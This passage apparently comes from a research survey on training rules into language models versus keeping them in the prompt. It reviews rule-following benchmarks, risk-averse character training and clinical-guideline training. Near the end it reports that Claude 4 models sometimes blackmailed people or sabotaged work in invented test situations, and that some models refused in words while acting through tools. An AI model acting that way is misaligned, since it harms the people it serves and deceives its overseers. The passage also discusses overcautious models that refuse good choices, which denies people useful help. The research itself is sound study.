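| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Averaged over the three changes, the models changed between 1.3% and 9.4% of their verdicts. Two of the models were slightly more accurate without the rule. The guard model did worst, answering "compliant" almost every time. Its result shows little about guard models in general, because Meta trained it on 14 fixed categories of harm and the researchers put legal rules in a slot meant for those categories.

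Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before answering didn't make any of them significantly more accurate on the cases where the rule had seemed to make no difference, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points.

### Easy cases and rules the model already knew

An unchanged verdict doesn't show that a model ignored the rule. If a company sold patients' records to advertisers, almost anyone would call that a violation without reading the statute. In an earlier audit, Sadhu and colleagues tested how much the wording of the cases reveals about the correct verdict. On the same dataset, a simple program that counted words and never saw a rule ranked a violating case above a compliant one about 90% of the time. Similar programs could solve three of the other six compliance benchmarks in the audit.

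The models may also have learned European data protection law in training, even though nobody set out to distil it, since its text and a great deal of commentary on it are on the web. Deleting the rule from the prompt can't show whether this happened or the case was easy, because the verdict stays the same either way.

In their rule-necessity control, Sadhu and colleagues picked out the cases where the rule mattered, meaning those each model got right with the rule and wrong without it. There were 187 for Llama-3.3-70B, less than 5% of its cases, and 94 for Qwen2.5-7B. On these cases, swapping in an irrelevant rule changed 73% to 78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts, compared with 8% to 12% over the whole set.

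The researchers conclude that models follow the rule closely when the answer depends on it, but the evidence is weaker than the jump in changed verdicts suggests. They had selected cases in which removing the rule changed the verdict, and substituting an irrelevant rule is much like removing it. They estimate that 67% to 72% of verdicts would have changed even if the new verdicts were unrelated to the old ones, and only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its estimate. Negating the rules in these cases changed between 33% and 52% of verdicts, although each of those samples had fewer than 60 cases.

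There are other reasons not to generalise from the low rates. All five models date from 2024 and couldn't reason before answering. The standard prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so a model may never have received the relevant clause. Llama-3.3-70B changed 32% of its verdicts on a set of contract questions where the rule and the text fitted together more tightly, though it was still right 79% of the time. The benefits office's limit of 5,000, which a model can't guess, should be closer to the contract questions.

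Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, which introduced the guard model of that name, ran a stricter version of the test. They took content that violated one rule in a list and deleted that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". The small model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply the policies in its prompt, did so only 36% of the time, and reordering the list lowered its accuracy from 82% to 74%. An earlier audit by Sadhu and colleagues paired two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone gave away the answer, and models handled these cases only when they reasoned step by step. A developer who keeps rules in the prompt therefore has good reason to let the model reason, despite the delay.

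### Applying many rules at once

A model may use the rules it receives and still combine them wrongly. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RuleWeaver* with 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They started with 200 simple if-then rules taken from government reports, contracts, how-to guides and book summaries. Over five rounds, they made each rule more complicated, for instance by adding conditions. Some of the final versions contained an exception, a conflict or a requirement that nothing may override.

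The researchers then wrote 96 scenarios, each of which needed five of these rules. The model received the scenario, a question and a pool of 200 rules, and had to answer the question and cite the rules it used. Another model marked each answer out of 100 against a list of criteria written for that scenario. Its total scores correlated well with those of human markers.

The best score was 53.8, by GPT-5.5, when all five rules came from the same kind of source, and 50.3, by Claude Opus 4.6, when they came from different kinds.

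| What the marker looked for | Share of points earned |
|---|---|
| No outside facts | 91% |
| Citations in the right format | 83% |
| Reasoning based on the rules | 38% |
| Final answer consistent with the reference | 36% |
| Exceptions and conflicts handled correctly | 30% |
| Correct intermediate conclusions | 21% |
| Conclusions carried from one rule to the next | 14% |

The models had most trouble when one rule's result determined how the next applied. The average score fell from 68 for chains of two steps to 31 for chains of four. In the benefits office example, the late claim for 6,200 from a sick claimant is a chain of two steps. Accuracy did not differ much between kinds of rule, ranging from 35% for rules with exceptions to 43% for rules with conflicts. Of the seven question types, questions about which rule takes priority had the lowest average score, at 28.

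Among answers that cited all five rules they needed, 75% still failed to connect the steps. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 25 with the pool of 200 rules and 41 when it received only the five it needed. An office with a long manual could therefore get better answers by sending the model only the relevant rules, but it would need a reliable way to choose them.

The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do. More capable models also lose less accuracy as rules get more complicated. When Wang and colleagues increased their decision trees from two levels to six, a small prompted model's accuracy fell from 72% to 13%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell only from 98% to 90%. *RuleWeaver*'s results also don't favour training the rules in, because a teacher with the rulebook in its prompt would pass the same mistakes on to its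 student.

### Training the rules in and supplying them as well

A developer can train a model on the rules and also keep them in its prompt. Training gives the model practice in applying the rules and helps it follow them if the prompt is missing, while the prompt gives it the current text to quote. The content moderation system in *SIRF* works this way. At OpenAI, the main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies in training, and a separate model, Safety Reasoner, checks outputs against the current written version.

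Training has to prepare the model to work both with the rules in its prompt and without them. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with the policy in its prompt and then used without it performed almost at random. A model distilled to work without the rules may also behave worse when someone puts them back in its prompt.

DynaGuard's result suggests that training a model to read rules carries its own risk. If the same rules appear in every training example, a model can learn the answers and stop using the text. To address this, Li, Zhao and Xiao gave each training example a different list of policies. The benefits office could do something similar. In examples with a rulebook, the limit would vary between, say, 3,000 and 8,000, and the correct advice would vary with it. In examples without a rulebook, the limit would always be 5,000. This mixture would encourage the model to use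 the limit in the prompt when there is one and default to 5,000 otherwise, although none of these studies tried it.

### Deletion as a test of what a model has internalised

If a verdict stays the same after the rule is deleted from the prompt, that is a warning sign in a model that is supposed to work from its prompt, but it is the goal for a distilled model. Developers can therefore use the same deletion test to measure what training has put in the weights. They also have to run it on the model from before training, because otherwise easy cases and rules the model already knew would count as successes.

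Suppose the office tests its assistant on 100 claims between 5,001 and 7,000, all of which need a senior officer, and gets these results.

| Correct referrals | Rulebook supplied | Rulebook deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96 | 10 |
| After training | 97 | 53 |

Before training, the rulebook added 86 referrals. After training, the assistant makes 43 of those without the rulebook, so it has internalised half of the rule's effect. An office that used the combined approach and tested only with the rulebook in place would see 97 correct referrals and would not find out how poorly the assistant performs without it.

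The office would also need to test claims below the limit. *Which Differences Matter?* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design that pairs two rules with two cases so that changing either the rule or the case changes the correct answer. For the office, one rule could excuse lateness caused by illness but not by travel, and the other could do the reverse.

| | Late because of illness | Late because of travel |
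|---|---|---|
| Rule excuses illness only | Accept | Reject |
| Rule excuses travel only | Reject | Accept |

An assistant that always excuses illness and never excuses travel gets two of the four right, and so does one that accepts everything. Only an assistant that responds to both the rule and the case can reliably get all four. In Lai and colleagues' arithmetic version, a small model trained on other rules answered 53% of the individual questions correctly but got all four right in only 13% of the sets.

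The office could use both tests on an assistant that has the rules in both its weights and its prompt. Deleting the limit of 5,000 from the prompt should not change its advice on a claim for 6,000, but raising the limit to 7,000 should. If the assistant still refers the claim after the limit is raised, it is following the limit in its weights, and editing the prompt will not be enough to change the rule.

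## Whether internalised rules carry over to decision support

Suppose an officer asks the benefits assistant what to do about a claim for 5,150. The claim arrived four days late because the claimant's sister was ill, and the claimant expects to withdraw 200 of it. The officer doesn't mention any rule.

The assistant first has to find the rules that apply. With the rulebook in its prompt, it can check the message against each rule, but an assistant with internalised rules has to recall them from the facts alone. It then has to apply the rules to the facts. The claim is above the 5,000 limit as it stands but below it after the withdrawal. The rulebook excuses illness, but it doesn't settle whether a sister's illness counts. The assistant should therefore know when to refer a case to a person. The third rule requires this for large claims, and it is also good judgement when the rules don't settle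 a case.

Caution alone is often enough to pass a safety test, but it is not enough for this work. An assistant that referred every claim would save no one any time, even though it would never break the third rule.

In decision support, a model applies its rules to someone else's decision. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to advise people on dilemmas improved its own conduct as an agent. Their misconduct tests did not measure the quality of its advice, which decision support depends on.

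### A numerical rule about risk

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy context distillation to teach four models a constitution with a numerical rule about risk. The rule comes from a safety proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, they argue that people could pay an AI with bad aims to cooperate if it disliked risk, because it would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of seizing far more.

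They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, under which a gain of x dollars has the utility

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

where α sets the strength of the aversion. Dhoot and colleagues use α = 0.01 per dollar.

Take a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. Winning has a utility of −e^(−1), or about −0.368, and losing has a utility of −1, so the average is −0.684. To find what the flip is worth, solve for the sure payment c with the same utility:

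−e^(−0.01c) = −0.684, so c = −100 ln 0.684 ≈ $38.

The target agent would take the flip over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. An agent that cared only about the average payoff would value the flip at $50.

Some versions of the constitution include worked examples, and in half of them the agent should take the gamble. The formula gives these values:

| Gamble | Average payoff | Worth to the target agent | Sure alternative | Right choice |
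|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $38 | $40 | Sure payment |
| 75% chance of $600 | $450 | $138 | $5 | Gamble |
| 10% chance of $100,000 | $10,000 | $11 | $3,000 | Sure payment |
| 95% chance of $2,000 | $1,900 | $300 | $150 | Gamble |

A 10% chance of $100,000 is worth only about $11 to this agent, because gains beyond a few hundred dollars add almost nothing to its utility. Such strong risk aversion may be useful in an AI that people might have to bargain with, but few customers would want it applied to their savings.

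Under the rule, the right choice doesn't depend on the agent's existing wealth, which is convenient for testing. If the agent already has w dollars, every utility is multiplied by the same factor, e^(−αw), so the ranking of the options stays the same.

### Training on everyday decisions

Each version of the constitution has the same eight core traits, written in the first person. They include accepting plainly good bets, writing out the calculation before choosing between gambles, and using a different α if the developers set one. Another trait limits the agent's caution to its own resources. When it acts for a user, it should follow the user's risk preferences.

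The researchers wrote 12 versions by varying the number of worked examples (zero, two or four), whether to include a list of utilities at different amounts, and whether to phrase the traits declaratively or procedurally. A declarative trait describes the agent ("I am risk-averse"), while a procedural trait describes what it does in a given situation ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control...").

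Each model was trained with a frozen copy of itself as the teacher, using the reverse KL over 500 steps of 128 answers each. The training cases were 960 free-form situations in 16 fields, including personal finance, insurance, legal settlements and farming. A sixth were requests for advice. In one, the user is deciding whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one that pays 20% more.

None of the situations used the format of the main test, which is a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities. That test comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). In one question, an agent with $70,000 in the bank has two options:

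- a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000
- a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000

The target agent chooses the smaller prize because, at these stakes, it values both gains almost equally and the smaller one carries a lower chance of the loss. A model could get this question right without any calculation by picking whichever option is less likely to lose.

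For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues also trained models directly on low-stakes menus, using three methods from the earlier study. One used worked answers, another used worked answers with some tied options mixed in, and the third used pairs of better and worse answers.

The table gives the percentage of right choices on the main test, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The student is the best of the 12 for each model.

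| Model | Untrained | Best student | Teacher with the same constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 86 | 87 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 91 | 88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 54 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 39 | 86 |

The Gemma students either nearly matched their teachers or beat them. The Qwen students improved much less, although their teachers followed the constitution about as well as the Gemma teachers did. More training might not have closed the gap, because the Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens and made most of their gains later.

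The researchers picked the best student by its score on this same test, so that score overstates how well the training works. The 12 students trained from Gemma-4-31B averaged 69%, and the worst scored 45%. Each student comes from a single training run.

### The same rule in other formats

A decision in real work rarely arrives as a menu of gambles. Dhoot and colleagues therefore wrote five more tests, each with one change:

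- The decision is part of a larger piece of work.
- The model acts through a software tool.
- Words such as "likely" replace the numerical probabilities.
- The model decides what share of a budget to put into a gamble.
- The gamble is close to the point where the target agent would be indifferent, and taking it is the right choice.

The table gives the average score on the first four of these, with the last one, the threshold test, in its own column.

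| Model | Untrained | Best menu-trained model | Teacher | Student | Student on the threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55 | 57 | 82 | 90 | 97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 50 | 92 | 95 | 98 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47 | 85 | 73 | 77 | 59 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | 83 | 85 | 75 | 0 |

The Qwen students, which did poorly on the menus, scored 90% and 95% here, compared with 46% to 57% for the Qwen models trained on menus. Many of the menu-trained models had learned the format along with the rule. When asked to divide a budget, they often answered in the style of their training examples and put the whole budget into the gamble. On Gemma, though, the best menu-trained models scored higher than the students, so the advantage of training on a constitution depends on the model.

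Qwen3.8-27B's student scored 39% on the menus but 95% on the altered formats, and the system prompts may explain part of the difference. On the menus, every model had instructions to think briefly, leave out its calculations and return only the label of its choice. On the altered formats, the student had an empty system prompt, as it did in training. The constitution requires a written calculation, and the Qwen students' typical answers to the budget questions were 2,451 and 3,924 tokens long. The menu scores may therefore understate what these students learned. A benefits office that adds "answer in one line" to its system prompt could lose some of the training's effect in the same way.

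### Caution near the threshold

A model that always gambles gets full marks on the threshold test, as all four untrained models did, and a model that never gambles gets zero. The result therefore means little without the other tests. Together, the tests show whether a model learned the rule or just a general preference for safety.

Gemma-4-31B's student had the highest score on the menus, yet it refused every good gamble on the threshold test. On every budget question, it put nothing into the gamble, usually answering in two tokens, while the target agent would have put in between 8% and 69%. With the constitution in its prompt, the same model took every good gamble on the threshold test. The student had learned to be cautious but had not retained the agent's specific level of risk aversion, even though its constitution describes the agent as "risk-averse, not timid".

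The training cases may be part of the problem. Only about 19 of the 960 situations mentioned a probability, so a student could match most of its teacher's cautious advice without practising the calculation. But the Qwen students trained on the same situations and did very well near the threshold, so this can't be the whole explanation.

For the benefits office, the equivalent failure would be an assistant that refers a claim for 1,200 as readily as one for 8,000.

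### Whose money is at risk

The original benchmark also includes gambles with computing time (in GPU hours), a user's money and human lives. In each case, a choice counts as right if it maximises the same utility formula. The table gives the percentage of right choices before training and for the best student.

| Model | GPU hours | User's money | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 19 → 75 | 23 → 57 | 16 → 32 |
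| Gemma-4-31B | 23 → 81 | 21 → 26 | 15 → 15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 → 54 | 45 → 55 | 39 → 33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29 → 43 | 32 → 40 | 28 → 28 |

The rule carried over well to GPU hours, which the constitution covers by naming "compute" among the agent's resources. It carried over less well to a user's money and hardly at all to lives.

Decision support involves other people's money, and under the constitution the agent should not impose its caution on users. A student that applied its own risk aversion to a client's investments would break this rule but score higher on the benchmark. Gemma-4-31B's small change, from 21% to 26%, is therefore arguably the better result, and Gemma-4-12B's jump to 57% may mean that its caution spread to choices where it didn't belong. The strongest menu-trained version of Gemma-4-31B scored 81% on users' money. Its training taught the formula without making the agent's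 own resources a special case.

However, a low score doesn't show that a student respects users, because a student that learned nothing about users would also stay close to its starting point. To tell these apart, the researchers could give the student the same investment choice on behalf of two clients, one who wants the highest average return and another who can't afford a loss, and then again with its own money. A student that had learned the whole constitution would follow each client's wishes and use the formula only for itself.

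The results on lives are even harder to call a failure, because the constitution gives a value for α per dollar and none for lives. If the target agent used the same number for lives, it would rather save 40 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 100 or none. Some people would agree with that choice, but it is a moral judgement that doesn't follow from a rule about an agent's money.

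### Wording and side effects

Declarative constitutions produced more risk-averse students than procedural ones on all four models. On Gemma-4-31B, students averaged 80% on the menus when trained from declarative versions and 57% when trained from procedural ones. The teachers barely differed, at 87% and 86%. An office that tested both styles only in a prompt would therefore miss the difference that appears after training.

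Dhoot and colleagues suggest that "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the model's whole character, while a procedural trait is tied to one kind of situation. Alternatively, the procedural traits may have changed fewer of the teacher's answers to everyday questions, leaving the student less to learn from. The study doesn't test either explanation. Worked examples usually lowered the scores, especially on Gemma, so a longer, more explicit rulebook doesn't necessarily make a better teacher.

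The training also made the students more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, although the constitution has no rule about time. On average over the 12 students, this preference rose from 33% to 72% on Qwen3.8-27B and from 7% to 26% on Gemma-4-31B.

The researchers also distilled an unrelated character who looks after a small mineral museum. This raised the preference for early rewards to 53% on Qwen3.8-27B, so some of the increase on that model came from the training process. The character had almost no effect on Gemma-4-31B, which suggests that the content of the risk rules was responsible there. A preference for early rewards would be a serious fault in an assistant giving pension advice, and a test of compliance with the risk rule would miss it. General knowledge barely changed on any model.

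### Turning clinical guidelines into code

Clinical guidelines resemble the benefits office's rulebook more than a risk attitude does, because they contain conditions, thresholds and exceptions, and a professional uses them to make decisions about someone else. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned such guidelines into training cases in four steps.

1. GPT-5.4 extracted recommendations from 841 US guidelines and wrote each one as a decision tree, with conditions such as "age 65 or over" and an action at the end of each branch.
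2. A program converted the trees into 2,793 short functions in the programming language Python. Each takes a patient's details and returns the recommended action.
3. The researchers generated patients and ran the functions to get the right action for each. GPT-5.4 then wrote an explanation that followed the branches the function had taken.
4. They also wrote counterfactual questions, in which one fact about the patient changes and the student works out the new recommendation. Each of these questions leaves out another fact, which the student has to infer from the original recommendation.

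A counterfactual question for the benefits office might describe a late claim for 1,200 that the office accepted, leave out the claimant's health, and ask what the advice would be if the claim were for 6,200. The student should infer that the claimant was ill, keep that fact while changing the amount, and conclude that the office should excuse the delay and escalate the claim. Questions like this supply the combinations of rules that the office's archive lacks.

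Shen and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on about 10,000 of these questions, then used reinforcement learning to reward the right action on the ordinary ones. The training questions included the function itself, so the models had the rule in their input during training.

The code gives the right answer only if it matches the guideline. When the researchers checked one recommendation, on collecting urine samples from children, they found that they had handled an exception wrongly. The guideline calls for a catheter when a reliable clean sample isn't available, but the function, which had passed all the automated checks, could recommend both methods.

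### Results with and without the guideline

The larger model, MedGuideX-9B, answered questions from four medical benchmarks without any guideline in its prompt. Its average accuracy was 58.9%, up from 53.3% before training. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.1% on medical exam questions and from 32.7% to 41.4% on diagnosing published cases.

These gains are useful, but they don't show that the model recalls particular guidelines. Three of the benchmarks test diagnosis, the fourth consists of general exam questions, and none measures agreement with the rules used in training. As with Ye and colleagues' medical scores, practice at medical questions could explain much of the improvement.

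Shen and colleagues compared this with other ways of using the same guidelines. Training on the raw text lowered average accuracy by 4.8 points, which agrees with Askell and colleagues' early argument that a model trained on a text learns to write like it. Retrieving guideline passages and adding them to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. But the retrieval matched passages by their words and cut each one to 700 characters, so this was a weak test of keeping rules in the prompt.

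In the comparison closest to context distillation, GPT-5.4 read the guideline and wrote the training answers directly, without running any code. Training on these answers raised accuracy by 6.5 points on published cases and 5.6 on exam questions, compared with 8.7 and 6.9 when the answers came from running the code. So most of the gain came from training on guideline questions, and running the code added 2.2 and 1.3 points.

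The researchers also tested the models on guidelines they had excluded from training. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 100 patient cases, with two edited versions of each. One edit left the recommended action the same and the other changed it. In this test, the prompt included the guideline passage.

| Percentage correct | Untrained | Trained on directly written answers | MedGuideX-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended action, all 300 cases | 58.7 | 64.3 | 68.3 |
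| Original and edited case, same action | 47 | 52 | 59 |
| Original and edited case, different action | 35 | 41 | 51 |

This result is good evidence that training on some guidelines can make a model better at applying others. But the model was given the new guidelines, so the result isn't evidence that it had internalised them, and it also supports keeping rules in the prompt.

Even when given the guideline, the trained model got both answers right in only about half of the pairs where the action should change. It recommended the right action in 68% of its answers, but two judge models rated only 59% and 60% of its answers as also applying the right rule to the right facts. An officer who checked the explanations for the other correct recommendations would have found a gap or an error. GPT-6.1 Sol also supplied the reference answers, so they may contain mistakes.

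Two physicians compared MedGuideX-9B's reasoning with GPT-5.0's and usually preferred MedGuideX-9B's. The researchers had selected the 30 cases partly because MedGuideX-9B's reasoning looked better on them, so the preference shows little about typical cases.

### Several valid paths to one recommendation

Each MedGuideX training case has one path through a decision tree. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) argue that this is too strict, because two clinicians can reach the same decision by different valid routes, and a model that follows one of them shouldn't lose credit because the training data contains the other.

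They also point out that following a guideline correctly may not narrow the options to one. In one of their cases, a woman's lung cancer has returned after treatment and she is in poor general health. These two facts lead to the right part of the guideline, but the model still has to choose between several similar options for palliative care.

Their method, GUIDER, uses one model in two roles. As a controller, it learns from annotated guideline paths and proposes four possible paths for each patient. As a policy, it sees only the patient's case, and it writes its own path and a final answer. The policy's reward is

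R = A + λAP

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, P measures how well the policy's path agrees with the four proposals, and λ is 0.2. The proposals that cover more of the annotated path count for more. Because A multiplies both terms, a wrong answer earns nothing even if its path is perfect. A correct answer with a poor path still earns most of the reward.

Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B on 10,466 examples and tested it on new cases from MedGUIDE, a multiple-choice benchmark based on cancer guidelines. The model had no guideline in its prompt. Accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. GPT-5.4 judged adherence, which is how closely the model's written path follows the annotated one.

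| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitating annotated paths and answers | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Compared with training on answers alone, training on annotated paths made the model much better at writing down guideline steps but 14 points worse at choosing the right answer. An office that judged assistants by how well their explanations matched the rulebook could therefore pick one that chooses the right answer less often. GUIDER avoided this trade-off. Proposing more paths seems to help, since accuracy was 77.1 with one proposal and 82.5 with four.

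The reward measures agreement between paths by counting shared words, but it ignores any word or number of one or two characters, so it treats the thresholds "kidney function below 30" and "kidney function below 60" as identical. The reward for a correct answer partly offsets this, because a wrong threshold will often lead to a wrong answer. But a model could write the wrong figure, still choose the right option and lose no reward. It could also lose some reward for using a correct synonym.

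GUIDER also improved on three benchmarks it had not trained on, but the scores remained low. On CancerGUIDE, which compares treatment recommendations with a reference, it rose from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 5. A score of 2 means the answer is only weakly related to the reference and has important parts missing or unsupported. On RealMedQA, which uses recommendations from the UK's health guideline body, it rose from 1.6 to 1.9.

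GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training, scored 2.6 and 2.8 on these two benchmarks, though it did worse than GUIDER on MedGUIDE. The training helped most on questions like those used in training. Bhatt and Zitnik report no result for a model with the relevant guideline in its prompt, so their study can't show whether a hospital would get better results by training the guideline into the model or by including it in the prompt.

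### How these methods differ from context distillation

Only the risk-aversion study uses context distillation in the strict sense. In the clinical studies, the main training signal is a correct answer from outside the student model, and a prompted teacher would not always give that answer.

| | Risk-aversion training | MedGuideX | GUIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the training signal | The same model with the constitution in its prompt | Code made from guidelines, with written explanations | Correct answers and annotated guideline paths |
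| Rules in the student's training prompt | None | The relevant rule, as code | None |
| Rules in the test prompt | None | None for the benchmarks; the guideline passage for unseen guidelines | None |

The benefits office could reasonably use both approaches. Code would supply the correct answers for the limit of 5,000. A prompted teacher model would write the answers on illness, and a person or another model would review those answers.

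### Untested parts of decision support

Finding the relevant rule is the part of decision support that these studies test least. The menus of gambles are plainly about risk, and the test on unseen guidelines supplies the relevant passage. On MedGUIDE, GUIDER is not given the name of the guideline, but the answer options narrow the possibilities.

The tests also don't measure whether a model hands a case over when it should. The model has to pick a gamble, an option, a diagnosis or an action. It gets credit for repeating a guideline's recommendation to refer a case, but not for recognising that the facts are incomplete or that the guideline doesn't settle the case, as with the claimant's sister. A model trained only on cases with a definite answer may even become less likely to say when there isn't one.

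None of the studies measures what people do with the advice. An officer may follow a wrong recommendation because the last fifty were right, or reject a correct one because the explanation is poor. A more accurate assistant could then lead to worse decisions if officers stopped checking it. To measure this, the office could randomly assign officers to work alone, with an assistant that has the rulebook in its prompt, or with one that has the rules in its weights. It would need to include some claims that the assistant is known to get wrong, and would score the officers' final decisions.

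## What happens in cases the training did not cover

Context distillation trains the student to match the teacher on the training cases. With N training claims, the benefits office minimises the average

L = (1/N) × [D(x₁) + D(x₂) + … + D(x_N)]

where D(x) is the KL divergence between the teacher's advice and the student's advice on claim x. A claim outside the training set has no term in this sum. Two students could both reach a loss of zero and still give opposite advice on a late claim for 6,200 from a sick claimant.

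The same weights produce all of the student's answers, so its advice on that claim isn't random. Learning to refer a claim for 7,000 also changes what the student does with a claim for 7,100. Training would be useless without this effect, but the loss doesn't control how far it spreads. Charakorn and colleagues describe distilling a text through many different questions as more robust, since a single question draws on only part of the text.

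*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions of internalisation that differ in which inputs they cover. Under the strict definition, the trained model gives the same output as the slower system it replaces on every possible input. Under the looser one, the two systems need only have nearly the same average loss on inputs from a particular distribution. Context distillation can at best be tested against the looser definition, so a claim that a student has internalised a rulebook is incomplete unless it specifies which cases it covers.

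### Three kinds of uncovered case

| Problem | Example at the benefits office | What test results on past claims can show |
|---|---|---|
| Training never exercised a rule | No training claim was above 5,000 | Nothing about that rule |
| A rare exception becomes common | Illness claims rise from 2% to 20% of the total | The new accuracy, if the office scored illness claims separately |
| A familiar rule appears in an unfamiliar form | Officers paste in scanned letters instead of typing summaries | Whether the student knows the rule, but not whether it can apply it to letters |

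The same event can cause more than one of these. An epidemic would make illness claims common and might also bring in certificates of a kind the office had never seen.

### When a rare exception becomes common

Suppose the student gives the right advice on 99% of ordinary claims and on 40% of claims that fall under the illness exception. If a share p of all claims are exceptions, its overall accuracy is

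(1 − p) × 0.99 + p × 0.40.

| | Exceptions are 2% of claims | Exceptions are 20% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary claims, per 1,000 claims | 10 | 8 |
| Errors on exceptions, per 1,000 claims | 12 | 120 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.8% | 87.2% |

The student hasn't changed, but it makes nearly six times as many mistakes.

Training can easily produce a student like this, because rare cases have little weight in the average loss. For example, exceptions might make up 2% of claims, with the student diverging from the teacher by 1 nat on exceptions and 0.02 nats on ordinary claims. The exceptions would then account for only about half of the loss, even though the divergence on them is fifty times larger.

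There is a general limit on how much a shift of this kind can change the error rate. It uses the total variation distance between the old mix of cases, P, and the new one, Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here that is ½ × (|0.98 − 0.80| + |0.02 − 0.20|) = 0.18. The bound is

|error under Q − error under P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The bound holds because only 18% of the probability has moved from one kind of claim to another. This raises the error rate by at most 18 points, which would happen if the student were always right on the first kind and always wrong on the second. The office could therefore be sure that accuracy would not fall below 97.8 − 18 = 79.8%. The actual fall is smaller, 0.18 × (0.99 − 0.40) = 0.106, or 10.6 points, because the student gets some exceptions right.

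The figure of 0.18 is also correct only if the kinds of claims within each group stay the same. If past illness claims mostly involved hospital stays and the new ones mostly involve depression, the distance is larger, and the 40% may no longer apply.

The bound is least useful when the student's error on the new cases is unknown. Suppose 20% of claims are now of a kind found in neither the training set nor the test set, while the rest are as before. Overall accuracy could then be anywhere from about 78% if the student gets every new claim wrong to about 98% if it gets them all right. If all officers switch to scanned letters, the old and new inputs don't overlap at all. The total variation distance is then 1 and the bound allows any accuracy, even though the student might read the letters well. Total variation measures only how much the mix of cases has changed, so the bound doesn't account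 for how hard the new cases are for the student.

Even a measured error rate can be too imprecise to use. A test on 1,000 typical claims would include about 20 exceptions. If the student got 8 of those right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on exceptions would run from 19% to 64%, and its forecast accuracy on the new mix would run from 83% to 92%. Narrowing that range much would require testing the student on more illness claims.

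### Familiar rules in new tasks

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) tests how well a student follows its teacher on tasks outside the training set. Its language-model experiment resembles off-policy context distillation. The teacher, GPT-5.2, carried out tasks in customer-records software, such as creating an account, either with or without a set of safety requirements in its context. The requirements included telling the user before saving personal information and warning of invalid email addresses. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to imitate each version of the teacher.

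They also trained small networks to fly a simulated drone to different targets by imitating teachers. One teacher ignored safety, one stayed out of forbidden zones, and one prepared for the worst possible gusts of wind. The table gives the students' imitation errors, which can be compared only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | No safety requirements | 15.8 | 16.9 |
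| Customer records | Safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Drone | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Drone | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Drone | Withstands gusts | 0.7 | 194.2 |

In the customer-records setting, the two students did about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the safe teacher's student did much worse, while the other student's performance barely changed. A developer who tested only on familiar tasks would have missed the difference.

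Slutzky and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes partly from safety itself, not only from poor training methods. A small change in the task may barely affect the obvious way of doing it but greatly change the safe way. For a simple class of control systems, they measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the correct output per unit of change in the task. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, this constant can be arbitrarily larger with safety requirements than without. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it is larger in every system, but it was larger in all of their simulations.

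The benefits office's rules have the same property. Claims for 4,990 and 5,010 are nearly identical, but only one needs a senior officer. Two late claims may differ only in one line about a hospital and still need different decisions. A student that generalises by treating similar claims alike, which usually works, will make mistakes on these claims.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of safety requirements from that of other extra instructions, so a long list of formatting rules might have been just as hard to carry over. The error measures disagreement with the teacher, not harm. The student was very small, so a larger one might have lost less.

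A model can also break a rule in one format that it follows in another. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in words while carrying out the forbidden action through a tool. Dhoot and colleagues' menu-trained models had a similar problem when the researchers changed the format of the decision. *Harness-Zero* found that some trained behaviours transferred much better than others.

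### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

The best-documented coverage gap in a released system is in the safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In invented situations, these models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from some other part of the training, such as the training for capabilities.
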